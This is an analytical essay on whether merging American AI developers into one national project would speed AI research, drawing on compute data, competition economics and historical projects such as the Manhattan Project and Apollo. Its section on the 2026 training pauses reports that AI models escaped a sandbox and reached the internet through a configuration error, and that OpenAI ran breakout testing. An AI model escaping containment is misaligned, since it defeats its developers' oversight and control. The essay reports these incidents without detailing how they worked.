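The best evidence on how fast discoveries spread comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI finds that the best of them were on average four months behind the best closed models between January and May 2026, or 8 points on its capabilities index. In October 2025, it had put the lag at around three months.

Estimates of the lag for particular abilities are often longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026, and about seven months on a test of assembling furniture from photographs. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found a cyber lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten.

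*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compared models on the benchmarks that mattered most at the time. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, then 4.8 and 6 months to match two leading models from the start of the current generation of agents. Cloutier and colleagues describe the time as halving with each generation, although 6 months is well over half of 8.5.

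These lags probably understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models* finds a gap almost twice as large on private benchmarks, which developers can't prepare for, though some of this may come from services that run the open models badly. The lags also count from a model's release, but the company has the model before then. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and Cloutier and colleagues' rough estimate for Anthropic's Mythos is 114 days.

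Still, the followers must be learning a lot from other projects. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. With an exponent of 0.43, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute would progress at 37 percent of the leader's speed, and would fall more than seven months further behind each year if it learned nothing from others. Epoch AI finds that open models' lag has instead stayed roughly constant.

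We can't infer s for five equal projects from this, because nearly everything the leader has is new to a distant follower, whereas equal projects would more often have found the same things already. Copying hasn't replaced research even for the followers, since MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

Matching a capability takes much less compute than reaching it first. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed to match a level of capability that earlier models had reached fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025, compared with the factor of three usually quoted for pre-training. At those rates, a project could match the result of a training run five times as large as its own after five to seven months. But if all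 five projects in a country did small runs, none of them would have a larger model to copy.

### What automation does to each channel

When research is faster, a delay of a few months makes rivals' discoveries less useful to a project, because it is more likely to have made them itself by the time it learns of them. Suppose half of all discoveries eventually reach rivals, after four months, and a project would take 12 months on average to make any given one itself. If it is equally likely to make the discovery at any time, 72 percent of the discoveries that arrive are still new, and s is 0.36. If automation makes research ten times as fast but the delay stays at four months, less than 4 percent are still new, and s falls to 0.02.

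| Speed ratio for five projects | Before automation | After, still a four-month delay | After, delay ten times shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 0.8 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Chips and staff | 1.4 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

Automation therefore increases the advantage of a full merger if discoveries still spread between projects at their old pace, but not if their spread speeds up as much as research does.

Staff moves will probably spread less knowledge between companies once AI research is automated. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that companies may need fewer human researchers, which could concentrate control over AI development in fewer hands. Fewer people would then have know-how to take to a rival, and AI systems doing research presumably won't resign to found one. Trammell says that, in some models of economic growth, keeping researchers from leaving speeds up technological progress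 tremendously. Baslandze and Vardishvili's findings suggest that the country would also lose out, because firms founded by former employees would no longer spread their founders' knowledge. Both effects could occur, since each company would keep more of its knowledge and its rivals would get less.

Companies may also keep their best models to themselves. Chan and colleagues note that companies first use the AI systems that matter for research internally, so a lot of automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. Rivals can't train on the answers of a model they can't use, and they may not know that a new method works until they see it in a product. Epoch AI expects that leading companies could restrict their strongest models to selected customers.

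So far, competition for customers has pushed companies to release models faster. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average in the current generation, versus every 120 days in the previous one. A company that earned more from using its best model for research than from selling access to it would have less reason to release it so quickly.

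Reproducing a rival's work could become much faster. AI agents are already fairly good at rebuilding something that exists, as in the tests with pandoc and the C compiler, and a project with millions of AI researchers could follow up every rumour. But even a company that immediately understood a rival's method would need to train a new model, which Epoch AI suggests might take three months. The rival would be improving its own model in the meantime.

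Most estimates of the lag give only the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, which could hide a widening gap. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 separates this from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Suppose a leader automates its research and works ten times as fast for four months, while a follower that had been level with it stops making progress. The follower is four months behind by the usual measure, but at the old pace it would need 40 months to reach the leader's current level.

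Automation seems more likely to lower s than to raise it. Staff moves and copying from outputs both depend on companies letting something out. Only reproducing known results clearly gets faster. But this is a judgement about incentives, since nobody has measured how discoveries spread between automated projects.

### Whether the largest project gains most from shared ideas

Pooled and split projects can both use ideas from universities, open models and other countries. Suppose these outside sources supply as many useful discoveries as one split project makes itself, and the split projects learn nothing from each other. If every project benefits equally from the outside discoveries, the ratio of the pooled project's progress to a split project's after automation falls from 3.3 to 2.2. But a project has to test an idea before using it. If the pooled project can test and adopt 3.3 times as many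 outside ideas as a split project, the ratio stays at 3.3.

The project with the most compute may also get more out of each idea, since some innovations, like the transformer, help most in large training runs. Epoch AI notes that leading companies still follow the academic literature and can copy smaller rivals, especially if those rivals publish their models. A small company that makes an important discovery usually can't expand before larger rivals adopt the idea, because new data centres take a year or two to build.

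This argument favours the pooled project if the split projects are equal, but it also favours the largest of several unequal ones. Suppose one company has 50 of the 100 units of compute and four others have 12.5 each. This split alone limits the pooled project's speed advantage over the largest company after automation to a factor of 1.7. If a quarter of each smaller rival's discoveries are new to the largest company and reach it, the advantage falls to 1.2.

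## Whether rivalry makes developers faster than a single national project

Rivals affect a project through the discoveries that reach it, but they also give it a reason to hurry. A developer that fears losing its customers may get more research out of the chips it has, and its investors may buy it more chips. It may also have to use more of its chips to serve customers, leaving fewer for research. Only the first of these effects belongs in a comparison between projects with equal compute. The other two change how much compute goes into research, which matters for a real merger.

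### What economists expect from rivals

The economist Kenneth Arrow, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), asked who gains most from an invention that makes a product cheaper to produce. Suppose a product costs $60 to make. Customers buy 40 units at a price of $60, and one unit fewer for every extra dollar. A monopolist would charge $80 and earn a profit of $400. If an invention cut the cost to $50, the monopolist would earn $625, so the invention is worth $225 to it. If many firms compete, the price is $60 and none makes a profit. An outside inventor could charge them $10 for each of the 40 units and earn $400. The monopolist gains less because part of its new profit replaces profit it already had.

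Arrow assumed that nobody else could enter the monopolist's market. A monopolist that fears a newcomer may have more reason to innovate than the newcomer does, since it has a monopoly to lose. A national project also needn't pursue profit. In the example, the invention is worth $450 to buyers and sellers together if the product sells at cost, so a government that wanted the greatest public benefit would value it more than the monopolist or the inventor would.

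Other economists modelled research as a race for a prize of value V that goes only to the winner. A firm that spends x makes the discovery at a rate of h(x) a year, its rivals together make it at a rate of a, and r is the interest rate. The firm's expected profit is

Loury (1979): V·h(x) / (r + a + h(x)) − x

Lee and Wilde (1980): (V·h(x) − x) / (r + a + h(x))

In Glenn Loury's version, each firm chooses how much to spend and pays it all at the start. More rivals lower a firm's chance of winning, so each firm spends less. In Tom Lee and Louis Wilde's version, each firm chooses a yearly amount and pays it until somebody wins. More rivals end the race sooner, so a firm pays for a faster pace over a shorter time, and each firm spends more per year. In both versions, the discovery arrives sooner when more firms compete, but the losers' spending is wasted.

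AI developers' contracts for chips vary in how firmly they commit the developer to spending. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists a deal that obliges Anthropic to pay Google at least $114.5 billion by July 2033, whether or not it uses the chips. Anthropic can cancel another deal, with SpaceXAI, at 90 days' notice from early 2027.

But firms in these models speed up by spending more, and if the country's stock of chips is fixed, they can't all buy more. The models therefore support the idea that rivalry makes a country build more compute, but give little reason to think it makes the country use each chip more productively.

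The best-known evidence is *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005), by Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and colleagues. They compared the profit margins of about 300 listed British firms in 17 industries with the firms' patents between 1973 and 1994, giving more weight to patents that later patents often cited. They also used privatisations and other policy changes to separate the effect of competition from its causes. Innovation was highest at intermediate levels of competition.

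Their explanation is that firms level with their rivals innovate to escape competition, while firms far behind give up if catching up would earn them little. More competition strengthens both reactions. The escape effect outweighs the discouragement when competition is weak, and the reverse is true when it is fierce.

The result is not settled. Aamir Hashmi (2013) repeated the analysis with American firms and found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation. Also, most of the British industries had low margins, so we can learn little from the data about an industry with a single protected producer.

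### What rivalry changes when the researchers are AI systems

Even if rivalry makes people work harder, the effect on research speed may be small. With an exponent of 0.32 on research labour, staff who do 20 percent more work speed up research by only 6 percent. Before automation, that gain would lower the speed ratio for a full merger from 3.3 to 3.1. Automated researchers presumably work at the same pace with or without a rival, so the ratio would return to 3.3 after automation. This slightly supports the claim that automation makes pooling more valuable.

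Managers still make the decisions that govern the whole project, such as which research gets chips, when to start a training run and how long to test a model. If rivalry improves these decisions enough to make the whole project 20 percent faster, the ratio after automation falls from 3.3 to 2.8. This effect can continue after research is automated, for as long as people run the companies.

Investors respond to rivalry too. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, describes OpenAI using its larger supply of chips than Anthropic's as a selling point. In its prospectus, the document it published before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors about falling behind. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company claims it will lose to its rivals unless it can "close the loop", meaning build AI that improves itself.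 Rivalry therefore gives companies a reason to automate research sooner, even if it does not make the automated researchers faster once they exist.

### Rivalry among American developers

The lead among AI developers changed twice in about half a year. According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, OpenAI looked unbeatable until the autumn of 2025, Google then overtook it, and Anthropic had taken the lead by the spring of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon closed much of the gap. But Axios considers revenue and reputation as well as model quality.

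Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) described the race between OpenAI and Anthropic that spring as too close to call. In Aghion and colleagues' terms, the two are level, so competition should push them to innovate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to agree that a leader spurs the others on, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

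These companies have different amounts of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the five leading American developers were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Developer | Compute (million H100 equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
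| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

A merger of all five developers would have 3.5 times OpenAI's compute. With the usual exponents, the added chips alone would make the merged project 1.7 times as fast as OpenAI before automation and 2.6 times as fast after it.

The developers' ranking by compute in the table doesn't match their ranking by progress. Second Thoughts reports a near-consensus among insiders that Anthropic had pulled ahead by early 2026 in the areas that mattered, while Meta had never produced a leading general-purpose model. With 68 percent of OpenAI's compute, Anthropic should have progressed about 15 percent more slowly than OpenAI. It could make up for that by being run about 18 percent better, or by learning more from others. A split project would need a far larger advantage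 of either kind to match a pooled one.

Competition also moves chips between companies without a merger. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes how Anthropic agreed to pay its rival SpaceXAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of one data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of another. SpaceXAI had built data centres faster than it could find good uses for them, and Anthropic had more customers than it could serve.

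### How many chips the country builds

The world had about 16 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, if chips take three months to install. The five companies used about 6 million of them. Some of the other roughly 10 million run smaller developers' models or recommend posts and advertisements, and many are in other countries. But if the pooled project could also acquire half of those 10 million, it would have 6.4 times OpenAI's compute and be 2.2 times as fast as OpenAI before automation and 4.0 times as fast after it. Little of that additional gain would come from ending rivalry, since a government could give the same chips to several companies.

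Over a longer period, the number of new chips matters more. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. We don't know how much of this growth comes from rivalry, because customer demand would make even a monopolist buy more chips.

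If competing companies kept quadrupling their compute every year and a pooled project only tripled its own, a pooled project that started with 3.5 times OpenAI's compute would still have more than OpenAI for a little over four years. That might be long enough to finish automating research, but the project's relative advantage would shrink every year.

Rivalry also can't make the companies' compute grow faster than the world's forever. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two leaders start with a fifth of the world's compute, and their share grows by a third each year, so they use about 80 percent of it within five years. After that, they can grow quickly only if factories produce more chips. In the meantime, competition for the same chips partly just raises chip prices. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30 percent between the start of 2026 and May, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI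 and Anthropic the most likely causes.

A government could fund chips that private investors would not. This may not be much of an advantage yet, since Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

### How many chips go to customers

A pooled project could also move chips from serving customers to research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving its products in 2025. In the first half of 2026, at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving paying customers, and at least 66 percent went to training, research and internal use of its models. Most of the rest went to free access to Claude.

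If five equal companies each spend half their compute on research and the pooled project spends all of its compute on research, the pooled project has ten times as much research compute as each company. The speed ratio for chips alone rises from 2.0 to 2.7 before automation and from 3.3 to 5.6 after. If the companies instead spend two-thirds on research, the ratio is 2.4 before automation and 4.5 after.

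The project has to turn customers away to free these chips, because customers would need about as much computing after the merger as before. It could do so because they would have no other leading American model to switch to, whereas a competing company that turned customers away would lose them to a rival. Ending duplicate products would also save some resources, mainly the staff and experiments behind five similar coding agents.

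Customers also pay for the research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. After also paying partner fees and marketing costs, it had about $10.8 billion left, which more than covered the roughly $5.9 billion of compute used for research and internal work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company still made an operating loss of $693 million after all its costs. A private company that stopped selling its models would soon have to buy fewer chips.

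A government could pay for compute with taxes instead. By the third quarter, Anthropic alone was spending nearly $40 billion a year on compute, so the bill for all five companies would be large. Congress would have to keep paying it as it grew.

So far, competition for customers hasn't obviously drawn compute away from Anthropic's research. The share of its compute spending used to serve paying customers fell from at most 44 percent in the first half of 2025 to at most 27 percent a year later, while its revenue grew 14-fold. Once AI systems do the research, a company might gain more from using a chip for research than from using it to serve customers. It could then shift compute to research without a merger, as long as its investors were willing to wait for returns.

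### A foreign rival as the spur

A single American project would still have a rival in China. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei thinks the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other, and Chinese models rarely trail them by more than 6 to 12 months. A government that wanted to stay ahead could therefore push a national project nearly as hard as competitors push a company. Forethought also points out that teams inside one project could race each other.

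But pressure from foreign rivals weakens as the project pulls ahead. Forethought argues that a larger lead would let the United States slow down later, and pooling compute is supposed to produce a larger lead. China might respond by centralising its own development, which would restore the pressure. It might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

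A follower may also put little pressure on the leader because its own progress depends on the leader's. Second Thoughts argues that Chinese developers rely heavily on American models, by training on their answers and by concentrating on areas where those models have succeeded. If the American project slowed down, its Chinese rival might slow down too, and the American managers would see no change in their lead. If one of two companies as close as OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, it would notice within months.

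### Buying chips and taking orders as a government

US government purchasing rules often put fair competition between sellers ahead of speed. In October 2019, the Pentagon awarded Microsoft JEDI, a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Amazon challenged the award, a court stopped the work in February 2020, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021. By contrast, in April 2026 alone, Anthropic, a private company, agreed to greatly expand its deals with Amazon and Google and added a third supplier, CoreWeave.

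These rules would slow the purchase of new chips more than the use of existing ones, so they matter little in a comparison that holds compute fixed. Congress could also exempt the project, or the government could pay a company to run it and buy on its behalf.

Political direction also affects how a national project uses the chips it already has. Officials might put military applications ahead of better research tools, or keep a weak line of research going because it employs people in a politically important area. Funding could also stop. In autumn 2025, a budget dispute shut down much of the US federal government for 43 days, and the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons sent about 1,400 employees home without pay.

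These handicaps would cancel the whole advantage of pooling chips only if they cut the project's speed by half before AI research is automated and by 70 percent afterwards. A badly run organisation could lose that much speed, but a few weeks of delay a year is a far smaller loss.

### The training pauses of 2026

A single project also means that one decision to stop could halt the whole country's work. American developers made several such decisions in 2026. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where developers test models.

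OpenAI paused frontier training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that this pause covered reinforcement learning and even the internal use of its frontier models. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its systems, repaired the flaws they found and resumed on 1 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

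On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was postponing the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as people intend). Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale research continues, that the company is moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, and that it may extend the delay.

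While OpenAI was paused in September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic delayed its own pre-training only after OpenAI had resumed, so at least one leading American developer was unaffected at any given time. If a pooled project had made OpenAI's decision in September, it would have stopped all the leading American training for 11 days.

The effect on average speed is small, though. An 11-day halt every year would lower the pooled project's speed ratio after automation from 3.3 to 3.2, and a complete six-week halt would lower it to 2.9. If each split project paused as often, the ratio wouldn't change. The pooled project would have to stop for more than eight months of every year to lose its advantage.

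A long halt is a more serious risk. If each project has a 10 percent chance of stopping for all of a given year, a country with one project has a 10 percent chance of making no progress that year. With five projects, the chance that they all stop would be one in 100,000 if they decided independently, but companies don't. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal for limits a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared. A serious accident at one company, or a new law, could also stop all of them.

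The pauses also show that companies can slow down despite rivalry, though it may keep the delays short. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic itself has adopted a 14-day wait, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay, because an index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy.

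There is some doubt about how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule and that Anthropic released two more models on 9 November. The prospectus had already listed the delay in October as something that might slow the company relative to its competitors, so the delay was at least not an afterthought.

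A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before using each new model for research could reduce the advantage of pooling more than an occasional halt would. Suppose that, after automation, a split project needs 60 days to develop each generation of models and the pooled project needs 18. If both then have to wait 75 days, they take 135 and 93 days per generation, so the pooled project is only 1.5 times as fast. With a 14-day wait, it would be 2.3 times as fast. The real reduction would be smaller, because both projects could keep doing research with their older models while they waited.

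## Pooled and divided national projects in history

The pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks, too short to tell how a national project would perform over several years, but older projects have had time to succeed or fail. A fair test of pooling would compare two efforts with similar goals and similar total resources, one pooled and one divided. No historical case fully meets that standard. In the best-known pairs, the pooled project also had far more money, so its structure may not explain its success.

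### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the US program that built the first atomic bombs, took just under three years and employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to *Project Management in Extreme Situations*. By the end of 1945 it had cost about $1.9 billion. General Leslie Groves controlled the whole project, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer ran the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bombs.

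One organisation held the Manhattan Project's money, but it pursued several methods at once. A bomb needed either plutonium, which reactors produce, or uranium 235, a rare form of uranium that is very hard to separate from the common form. In October 1942, scientists told Groves that their estimate of how much material a bomb would need was correct to within a factor of ten. According to *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011), Groves's rule under such uncertainty was to build two plants if he had one good method and one promising one, because time mattered more than money. He built full-scale plants to make plutonium and to separate uranium by two different methods.

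Los Alamos also worked on two main bomb designs. Most of the effort went into a gun that fired one piece of material into another. A small group worked on implosion, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium from all sides.

In 1944 the Manhattan Project ran into trouble with both uranium and plutonium. It had a workable design for a uranium gun, but neither uranium plant was enriching its product enough. Plutonium would soon be available, but the first to come from a reactor split spontaneously five times as often as earlier samples, so a plutonium gun would have gone off too early and fizzled. Within two weeks, Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion. Groves added a third method of separating uranium, thermal diffusion, and gave a contractor 90 days to build the plant. He then ran the three uranium plants in sequence, so that each enriched the output of the one before.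 The bomb dropped on Hiroshima in August 1945 was a uranium gun, and the one dropped on Nagasaki used plutonium and implosion.

Lenfle concludes that pursuing several approaches in parallel has benefits beyond the chance to pick the best one. The Manhattan Project's leaders also moved people between approaches, combined competing methods and added new ones. He thinks this requires a powerful central management that can see the whole effort. Separate companies would have struggled to turn their rival plants into one production line.

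The leaders of the Manhattan Project rejected thermal diffusion at the start, but the physicist Philip Abelson kept working on it for the Navy, outside the project. The project later built a thermal diffusion plant for less than 1 percent of its total budget, and Lenfle thinks that using the method very probably saved the uranium bomb. The pooled project therefore depended on an idea that survived because the Navy was paying for it.

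Pooling made the larger plants possible. In the official history *The New World* (1962), Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson put each of the two main uranium plants at about a quarter of total spending and the plutonium works at slightly over a fifth. If five projects had split the money equally, none could have completed even one of these plants.

Germany began uranium research in 1939. In *Eine Waffenschmiede?*, Mark Walker (2005) describes how the army's weapons office took over a leading physics institute in Berlin and put one of its own physicists, Kurt Diebner, in charge. Werner Heisenberg, the country's most prominent theoretical physicist, supervised one series of reactor experiments in Leipzig and another in Berlin. When two other scientists proposed reactor experiments, he used his prestige to preempt them. He and Diebner later became bitter rivals.

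This division may have kept Germany from building a working reactor. Heisenberg's last experiment used 664 uranium cubes, too few to sustain a chain reaction, while another 400 were elsewhere in Germany, according to Cosmos' *Physicists-turned-sleuths hunt for WWII German uranium*. Timothy Koeth and Miriam Hiebert, who describe tracing the German uranium in *Tracking the journey of a uranium cube* (2019), think the Germans might have succeeded by pooling the cubes. A chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, so splitting the uranium can leave every group without a working reactor. But rivalry may have improved the design. According to the Nuclear Museum, Diebner's group had designed a more efficient reactor than Heisenberg's.

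A reactor would still have been a long way from a bomb, and the effort's small size explains the lack of a German bomb better than its divisions do. Walker counts only a few dozen scientists on the project in its first two years, yet finds that German and American results were comparable until the summer of 1942. The United States then invested massively, while the war made research in Germany harder. The German army had decided in the winter of 1941–42 to keep the work at laboratory scale. PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb* points out that Germany's spending on rockets was on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

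The German scientists mostly blamed a lack of resources. British officers secretly recorded them in captivity after the war, and in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* Walker quotes Heisenberg as saying that in 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask for 120,000 men. Heisenberg also told an officer that the group had made further progress in captivity by pooling what its members knew. This is weak evidence for pooling, because he was trying to persuade the Allies that the group was valuable.

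### The race to the Moon

In May 1961, President Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing. One civilian agency, NASA, ran the Apollo programme. It cost about $25 billion and employed about 400,000 people at its peak, most of them at contractors.

NASA spent Apollo's first year comparing ways to land astronauts on the Moon. One option was to fly directly to the surface in a huge rocket. Another was to assemble a ship in orbit around the Earth, which the rocket designer Wernher von Braun's centre preferred. A third was to leave the main ship in orbit around the Moon and land in a small craft. In June 1962, von Braun gave up his centre's preferred option and accepted the third. NASA announced the decision in July, and his centre went on to build the rocket that carried astronauts to the Moon in 1969. Apollo settled on a single plan only after its leaders had studied the alternatives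 on paper, which cost little.

That same July, the Soviet Union settled its own largest technical dispute, with a very different result. *Fighting Each Other* (Siddiqi, 2014) describes the dispute over the N-1, the giant rocket that the chief designer Sergei Korolev was developing. Korolev wanted engines that burned kerosene with liquid oxygen because they could lift more. Valentin Glushko, the country's leading engine designer, wanted toxic propellants that could be stored in a rocket for years, a great advantage for military missiles. An expert commission unanimously backed Korolev, but Glushko refused to build the engines. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, tried to reconcile the two men and failed. Korolev gave the work to Nikolai Kuznetsov, an aircraft engine designer whose organisation had never flown a rocket engine.

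Glushko then joined another designer, Vladimir Chelomei, in proposing a rival Moon rocket. The government funded it until 1968, although more than 500 organisations were already working on the N-1. Glushko's military engines took up most of the facilities at the main engine test site, and the N-1 programme never built a stand for testing the whole first stage. All four N-1 launches failed, and the government ended the programme in 1974.

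The Soviet government had also divided the lunar missions. Siddiqi (2004), in *A secret uncovered*, examines the decree that approved a Soviet Moon landing in August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech. The decree gave the landing to Korolev and a crewed flight around the Moon to Chelomei. *Challenge to Apollo*, NASA's history of the Soviet programme, describes an order to the two designers to unify their spacecraft work. In October 1965, Korolev also took over the flight around the Moon, but no Soviet crew ever made that flight.

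A shortage of money and time could explain the failure even without rivalry. The lunar programme's 4.5 billion roubles equalled about $5 billion at the official exchange rate, a fifth of Apollo's cost, though that rate is a poor guide to what the money could buy. The decree called for a landing by 1967 or 1968, only three or four years away, whereas Kennedy had allowed more than eight. The missile forces controlled the budget, as the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission notes, and their priority was missiles. Smithsonian Magazine nevertheless ranks chaotic management above the late start. The two explanations are hard to separate, because rival projects used some of the money and test facilities that the N-1 lacked.

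The Soviet case also shows that common ownership is not enough to pool a country's resources. Every organisation in the dispute belonged to the same state, which had made a formal decision, but Glushko could still refuse to cooperate because his engines were so important to the military. Air & Space Magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race* adds that he had influential friends in the Communist Party. A government that merged AI companies on paper could have the same difficulty if each company's former head kept a powerful patron.

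The Soviet atomic bomb project had avoided this problem. Siddiqi describes it as an exception, with almost limitless resources and no internal competition until at least the late 1950s. The project tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans. But Soviet spies had supplied the design of the American plutonium bomb, so we can't credit the project's structure alone for that speed.

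### Rival missiles

The United States did better with rival projects in the 1950s, when the Air Force, Army and Navy all built long-range missiles. In 1954, a committee led by the mathematician John von Neumann advised the Air Force to speed up Atlas, its first missile meant to reach the Soviet Union. National spending on long-range missiles grew from roughly $160 million in 1955 to more than $1 billion in 1957.

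In 1955, the Air Force programme under General Bernard Schriever hired another company to build Titan as an alternative to Atlas, with a sturdier frame and a different arrangement of engines. Schriever also had pairs of contractors develop competing versions of major components. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) quotes a paper by Lenfle and a colleague that likens the first ballistic missile projects to the Manhattan Project, because both relied on parallel trials and trial and error. Atlas and Titan therefore count as evidence for running several approaches under one management, rather than for separate organisations.

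The Air Force's Thor and the Army's Jupiter missiles were true rivals. The Defense Department approved both in late 1955, although they had nearly the same engine and the same intended range, about 1,500 miles. Each service campaigned for its own missile in Congress and the press, as Michael Armacost recounts in *The Politics of Weapons Innovation* (1969). Jupiter made its first successful long-range flight in May 1957, and Thor followed that September. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October, the department ordered both missiles into production. It had retired both by 1963. Building two similar missiles provided some insurance against failure but explored few new ideas.

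Polaris is a better argument for keeping organisations separate. The Navy began as the Army's partner on the Jupiter missile, but its officers did not want a missile full of liquid oxygen on a ship. At the end of 1956 the Navy left to develop a smaller, solid-fuel missile that submarines could fire. The first submarine armed with Polaris went on patrol in November 1960, about two years earlier than the Navy had planned before Sputnik. A single missile agency might well have kept everyone on liquid fuel, which was further advanced, because only the Navy had a strong reason to want solid fuel.

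Sputnik also explains much of this speed, because it brought all the services more money and urgency. In *The Polaris System Development* (1972), Harvey Sapolsky gives much of the credit to the Polaris office's political skill, which won it support and kept outsiders from interfering.

The Soviet Union, with a more concentrated effort, flew an intercontinental missile first. It approved the R-7 in May 1954, around the time the Americans sped up Atlas. Korolev designed the rocket, and Glushko, who was still cooperating with him, built the engines. The R-7 flew successfully in August 1957, and Atlas first covered its full range in November 1958. However, early versions of the R-7 could take 20 hours to prepare, which Siddiqi says made them practically useless for a surprise attack. The divided American programme was therefore arguably faster to produce a weapon that its military could rely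 on.

### The human genome

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a publicly funded effort to read the full sequence of human DNA by 2005, for about $3 billion. Two American agencies led it, and laboratories in several countries divided the genome among themselves. The laboratories mapped large pieces of DNA and then sequenced each piece.

In May 1998, the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, soon called Celera, would sequence the human genome in three years for about a tenth of the public Human Genome Project's budget. Celera planned to break the whole genome into random fragments, sequence them and use computers to put the sequences back together.

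The public project responded within months. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, greatly increased its funding for the main British laboratory. By October, the American leaders had moved the target date for finishing from 2005 to 2003 and added a rough draft, due in 2001. In March 1999 they moved the draft's due date up to the spring of 2000 and concentrated most of the sequencing in five large centres, so competition from outside made the public project more centralised. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000, and the public project finished its sequence in April 2003.

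Celera probably deserves some credit for this acceleration. Two of the public project's leading scientists, Robert Waterston and John Sulston, had proposed a faster schedule in the mid-1990s, but the project had not adopted it. Competition from Celera seems to have made the project's leaders willing to act on the idea.

Better technology is the main competing explanation. At about the same time, Celera's parent company brought out much faster sequencing machines, which it also sold to the public laboratories. With those machines and growing budgets, the public project would probably have beaten its original schedule anyway.

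Celera did not work independently either. It combined its own data with the new data that the public laboratories released every day. Waterston, Sulston and Eric Lander argued in 2002 that Celera's published sequence therefore did not prove that its method worked on its own, which Celera's scientists disputed. Celera also restricted the use of its data. The economist Heidi Williams (2013) found that this reduced later research and product development on the affected genes by about 20 to 30 percent. Rivalry may have produced the sequence sooner while making some of it less useful for a time.

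### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason. It spent about 54 billion yen, or roughly $400 million. A new central institute borrowed its researchers mainly from the large electronics companies, which otherwise competed with one another.

The institute's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, and his colleagues committed the programme to logic programming from the start. In this method, a programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. The institute also designed machines that could draw many such conclusions at once. Companies built five versions of the final machine, but all five ran the same programming language. The programme therefore tried several hardware designs without testing whether logic programming was the right foundation.

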